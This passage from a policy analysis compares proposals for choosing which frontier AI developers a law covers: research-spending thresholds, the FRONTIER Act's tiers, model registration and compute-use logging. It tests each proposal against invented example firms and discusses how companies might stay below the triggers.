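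For a scope rule, the developer could run the first tests during training, since only it can test the model that early, and report the results, the tools it used and the number of attempts it made. A government laboratory or an assessor that the developer does not pay could then repeat a sample of the tests on the finished model. Regulators could use the developer's records to check whether both had used similar tools and numbers of attempts, and a large gap between their scores would be a reason to investigate.

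## Proposals to regulate the company instead of the model

An entity-based rule covers a company because of a feature of the company itself, such as its revenue or research spending, whereas compute thresholds and capability tests start from a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for applying such rules to frontier AI. It argues that the law should single out the few large companies at the frontier and examine everything risky they do.

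### Risks outside the model

Proponents of regulating the company describe some dangers that have little to do with any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such sabotage. Rules about the properties of models would not address any of these failures.

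Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Suppose a laboratory's best model is a skilled autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons, while a weaker model has that knowledge but cannot do much with it. Each might pass a safety test alone. Dozens of small models working in parallel may also be as dangerous as one large model, even if none comes near a compute threshold.

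Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that models change too fast for statutes to keep up. For example, a developer might use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with compute below the threshold. Legislators would have to decide in advance whether the new model's origin makes it covered. The list of frontier companies changes more slowly, and a legislator with no technical training can follow their spending.

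Finally, dangerous abilities may appear during training or internal use, before any release. If finding such an ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for one. A company that the law already covers has less reason to avoid looking.

The main comparison in these proposals is with finance. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as companies, but approves medicines one product at a time. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its maker does later, while a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. Frontier AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their systems after release and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them.

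The comparison with banking is weaker on how to choose which companies to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues note that American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny. A bank's assets roughly indicate how much damage its collapse would do, whereas an AI developer's budget shows only that it is probably building something powerful. Bank regulators also know which companies are banks, because a bank needs a licence to open.

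### A billion dollars of research

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The spending counts only if the work is expressly or foreseeably aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person or better. They offer the figure as an illustration and suggest that a law could instead count only spending on compute.

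The leading developers are far above this threshold. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Of the four invented firms, the rule would cover Firm A, the laboratory, which spends $3 billion a year on AI research. It would also cover Firm C, the retailer, if more than half of its $2 billion goes on general-purpose models. It would not cover Firm B, the start-up, or Firm D, the small laboratory with near-leading cyber scores, because each spends less than a tenth of the required amount.

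Three weeks before Ball and Ramakrishnan published their proposal, Bommasani and colleagues called generic thresholds for developers "generally undesirable". They compared four kinds of threshold and recommended starting with the kind that fits the purpose of the law.

| What the threshold measures | Example | Purpose it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Sparing small businesses |
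| The cost of the model | Training compute | A cheap first filter |
| The model itself | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Preventing misuse |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Limiting harm from widespread use |

They object to the first kind partly because ordinary measures of size work badly in this industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had few employees for their importance, and revenue does not separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

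Measuring AI research spending avoids some of these problems. It leaves out C's grocery sales, and a company knows its budget before it starts training, so it has time to prepare for its duties. But the measure could still miss small developers like DeepSeek, which was Bommasani and colleagues' other objection.

### Small, large and divided companies

Firm D could spend ten times as much on research and still be below $1 billion. Among real developers, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, spent about $220 million, according to Denain and Wu. Adding salaries would probably not bring either firm up to the trigger.

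Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they "do not have any very good answer". They suggest a separate set of rules if only a manageable number of such firms exist, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if there are too many. They still want special rules for the largest developers, whose systems would pose new kinds of risk. This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but another law would have to deal with D. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests one way to do this, with several thresholds, any one of which is enough to cover a system. One threshold is for general capabilities and the others are for specific risks.

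Regulating a large company with harmless models is a smaller problem if the duties are light. If the company had to report every few months on what its models can do and how it tests them, the report could be short. Requiring it to pay for a full safety audit of a mediocre model would be harder to justify.

A company could also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries, each below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat several linked companies as one employer, and bank regulators look for common control. They expect any such attempt to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. This argument is convincing for OpenAI, but less so for a company not yet seen as a frontier developer.

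Using contractors would not help much, because what a company pays an outside laboratory to develop a model is still spending on AI development. Discounts are a better way to stay below the trigger. Suppose a laboratory uses chips that would normally cost $1.2 billion a year to rent, but a cloud company that owns some of its shares charges 30% less:

$1.2 billion × 70% = $840 million

If the laboratory's other research costs are below $160 million, it escapes the rule without doing any less research.

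The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the U.S. House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, counts money spent on AI development, training, modification, security or evaluation as research spending, however the company treats that money in its accounts or tax returns. A developer could not lower its total by recording research as a long-term asset instead of a cost.

The company would still have to divide shared costs. If it spends $3 billion a year on data centres that both serve customers and train models, assigning 30% of that to development gives $900 million, while assigning 35% gives $1.05 billion. An honest accountant could defend either figure. Companies that wanted a fashionable industry code had similar freedom in dividing sales between lines of business.

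Counting security and evaluation also means that a developer just below the threshold could cross it by doing more safety work. Casper and colleagues suggest leaving safety work out of the count, which removes that problem but gives developers a reason to label other research as safety work.

### Combining company and model

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine the two approaches. For example, it could cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and impose duties on the whole company, including how it guards its secrets. They think this could be a sensible step towards a fully entity-based rule, though legislators would still have to decide how to count compute. California's law already combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold of $500 million.

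The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the tier below. A company's revenue and spending include those of its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Training compute | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | The same | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
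| Very large | The same | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

To qualify for the "large" tier, a company must spend an average of at least $333 million a year, a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. The bill's definition of an affiliate refers to companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so read literally it excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but Congress could rule it out by adding a few words.

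*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the American advocacy group ARI, proposes a simpler combination. It would cover developers that have both trained, or started training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and spent $100 million on training AI models in the past year. The next table assumes that each company's finances stay the same for three years, and that the companies above 10²⁶ FLOP spend at least $100 million a year on training.

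| Developer | Ball and Ramakrishnan | FRONTIER Act | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Covered | Large | Covered |
| Firm B | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Firm C | Covered if over half its AI spending is on general-purpose models | Large | Covered |
| Firm D | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, no revenue and $4bn a year on research | Covered | Lowest tier | Covered |

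Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects to how the FRONTIER Act treats laboratories like the last one. That laboratory spends $12 billion in three years but avoids the heavier duties because it sells nothing. King would put a developer in the top tier if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. This would include the laboratory, but also C, because of its grocery sales. Using only the spending threshold would include the laboratory without changing C's tier.

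King also notes that officials could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it. He would let them lower it too, and would add benchmark scores as another way for a model to qualify. Of these proposals, only the benchmark scores might cover Firm D.

### Registration

Any of these triggers works better if companies have to declare themselves. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of frontier models, an idea she first put forward with two colleagues in 2023. She argues that governments, which already keep registers of cars, pesticides and companies, cannot regulate models they do not know about.

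A developer would have to register each of its most advanced models before offering it in the country. The developer would tell the government how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests the developer ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to meet any standard, and the information would stay confidential. The developer would face penalties for fraud or for leaving out information.

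Business customers would also have to check that a model is registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country. Developers who didn't register a model would then lose sales, and the government could stop the use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. These checks would miss a model with no customers, such as one that C uses only in its own warehouses. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for its own use should have to check.

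A company chooses which facts to mention in its advertising, so even an honest advertisement can leave out everything a regulator needs. Presto could call its drive-through system "our technology" or say nothing, and it got into trouble only because the phrase misled investors. On a government registration form, it would have had to answer a specific question, such as who trained the model, and a false or missing answer would have been a violation.

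The FRONTIER Act would register companies instead of models. A large frontier developer would have to file a statement of its names, offices, main owners and contacts before it could develop or use a frontier model. The Department of Commerce would publish a list of the companies that had filed. Failing to file, or filing false information, would carry a penalty of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which A could easily afford. The list would not solve the problem of "null compliance", because the statement would include no compute or spending figures and exempt companies would not file one.

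### Sorting a company's computing by purpose

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose records that could settle some of these arguments. The records are meant to let outsiders verify that AI companies have moved computing away from making models more capable. Each company would log all its computing in chip-hours, along with the user, the type of chip and the kind of work. It would then sort the work into categories such as serving customers, checking for misuse and "capabilities" research.

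They define capabilities research as any computing that helps make models more capable, even if it also improves safety. This includes training models, generating data, experimenting with algorithms, and running models internally to support that work. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define precisely, but say the exact line matters little as long as companies cannot make large gains with computing from the other categories. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that the line is hard to draw because most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and the company knows much more about it than the regulator does. If mixed work counts as capabilities research, the regulator does not have to judge how much of each project was about safety.

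In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company uses 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. With a log of computing use like this, the company with $3 billion of data centres could no longer choose freely between 30% and 35%. A law could even cover any company that uses more than a set number of chip-hours for capabilities research, which would exclude a business that only runs other firms' models.

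The log does not solve the problem of finding developers, though. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the results in the safety frameworks they write under California's SB 53, so the system would initially apply to companies the law already covers. The companies would later move the figures to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability, and have an outside auditor check them.

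### What regulators can already find out

| Proposal | Information it needs | Existing records that help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Annual spending on general-purpose AI research | Accounts; claims for research tax credits | The share spent on general-purpose AI; plans for the current year |
| FRONTIER Act | Compute, and a group's revenue and AI spending | Accounts, for revenue | Compute; a division of shared costs |
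| Hadfield | Each model's data, compute, tests and known risks | Published documentation, if any | Most of it |
| Dean and Larsen | The purpose of all computing | Cloud bills, for the amount of computing | The purpose |

A company's financial accounts are the best place to start. American public companies report their research and development spending in audited accounts, but they do not have to say how much of it went to AI. Private companies usually do not publish accounts. Tax officials see more detail when a firm claims a research tax credit, but American law keeps tax returns confidential, so an AI regulator would generally need permission from Congress to use them.

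Cloud companies' records would show which customers rent enough chips for a large training run. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required reports on very large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check. Outsiders can estimate these figures, as Epoch AI does in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but Epoch's estimates cover only five of the largest developers, which any frontier law would include anyway.

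A regulator could therefore use public accounts to list companies that spend more than $1 billion on research, and require each to state, under penalty, how much of that went to general-purpose AI. Most drug makers and car companies on the list could answer in a sentence. C would have to disclose its model. For private companies, the regulator would need the power to demand accounts or cloud records. D would not appear on the list, and even its complete accounts would show only a small company with a $90 million research budget.
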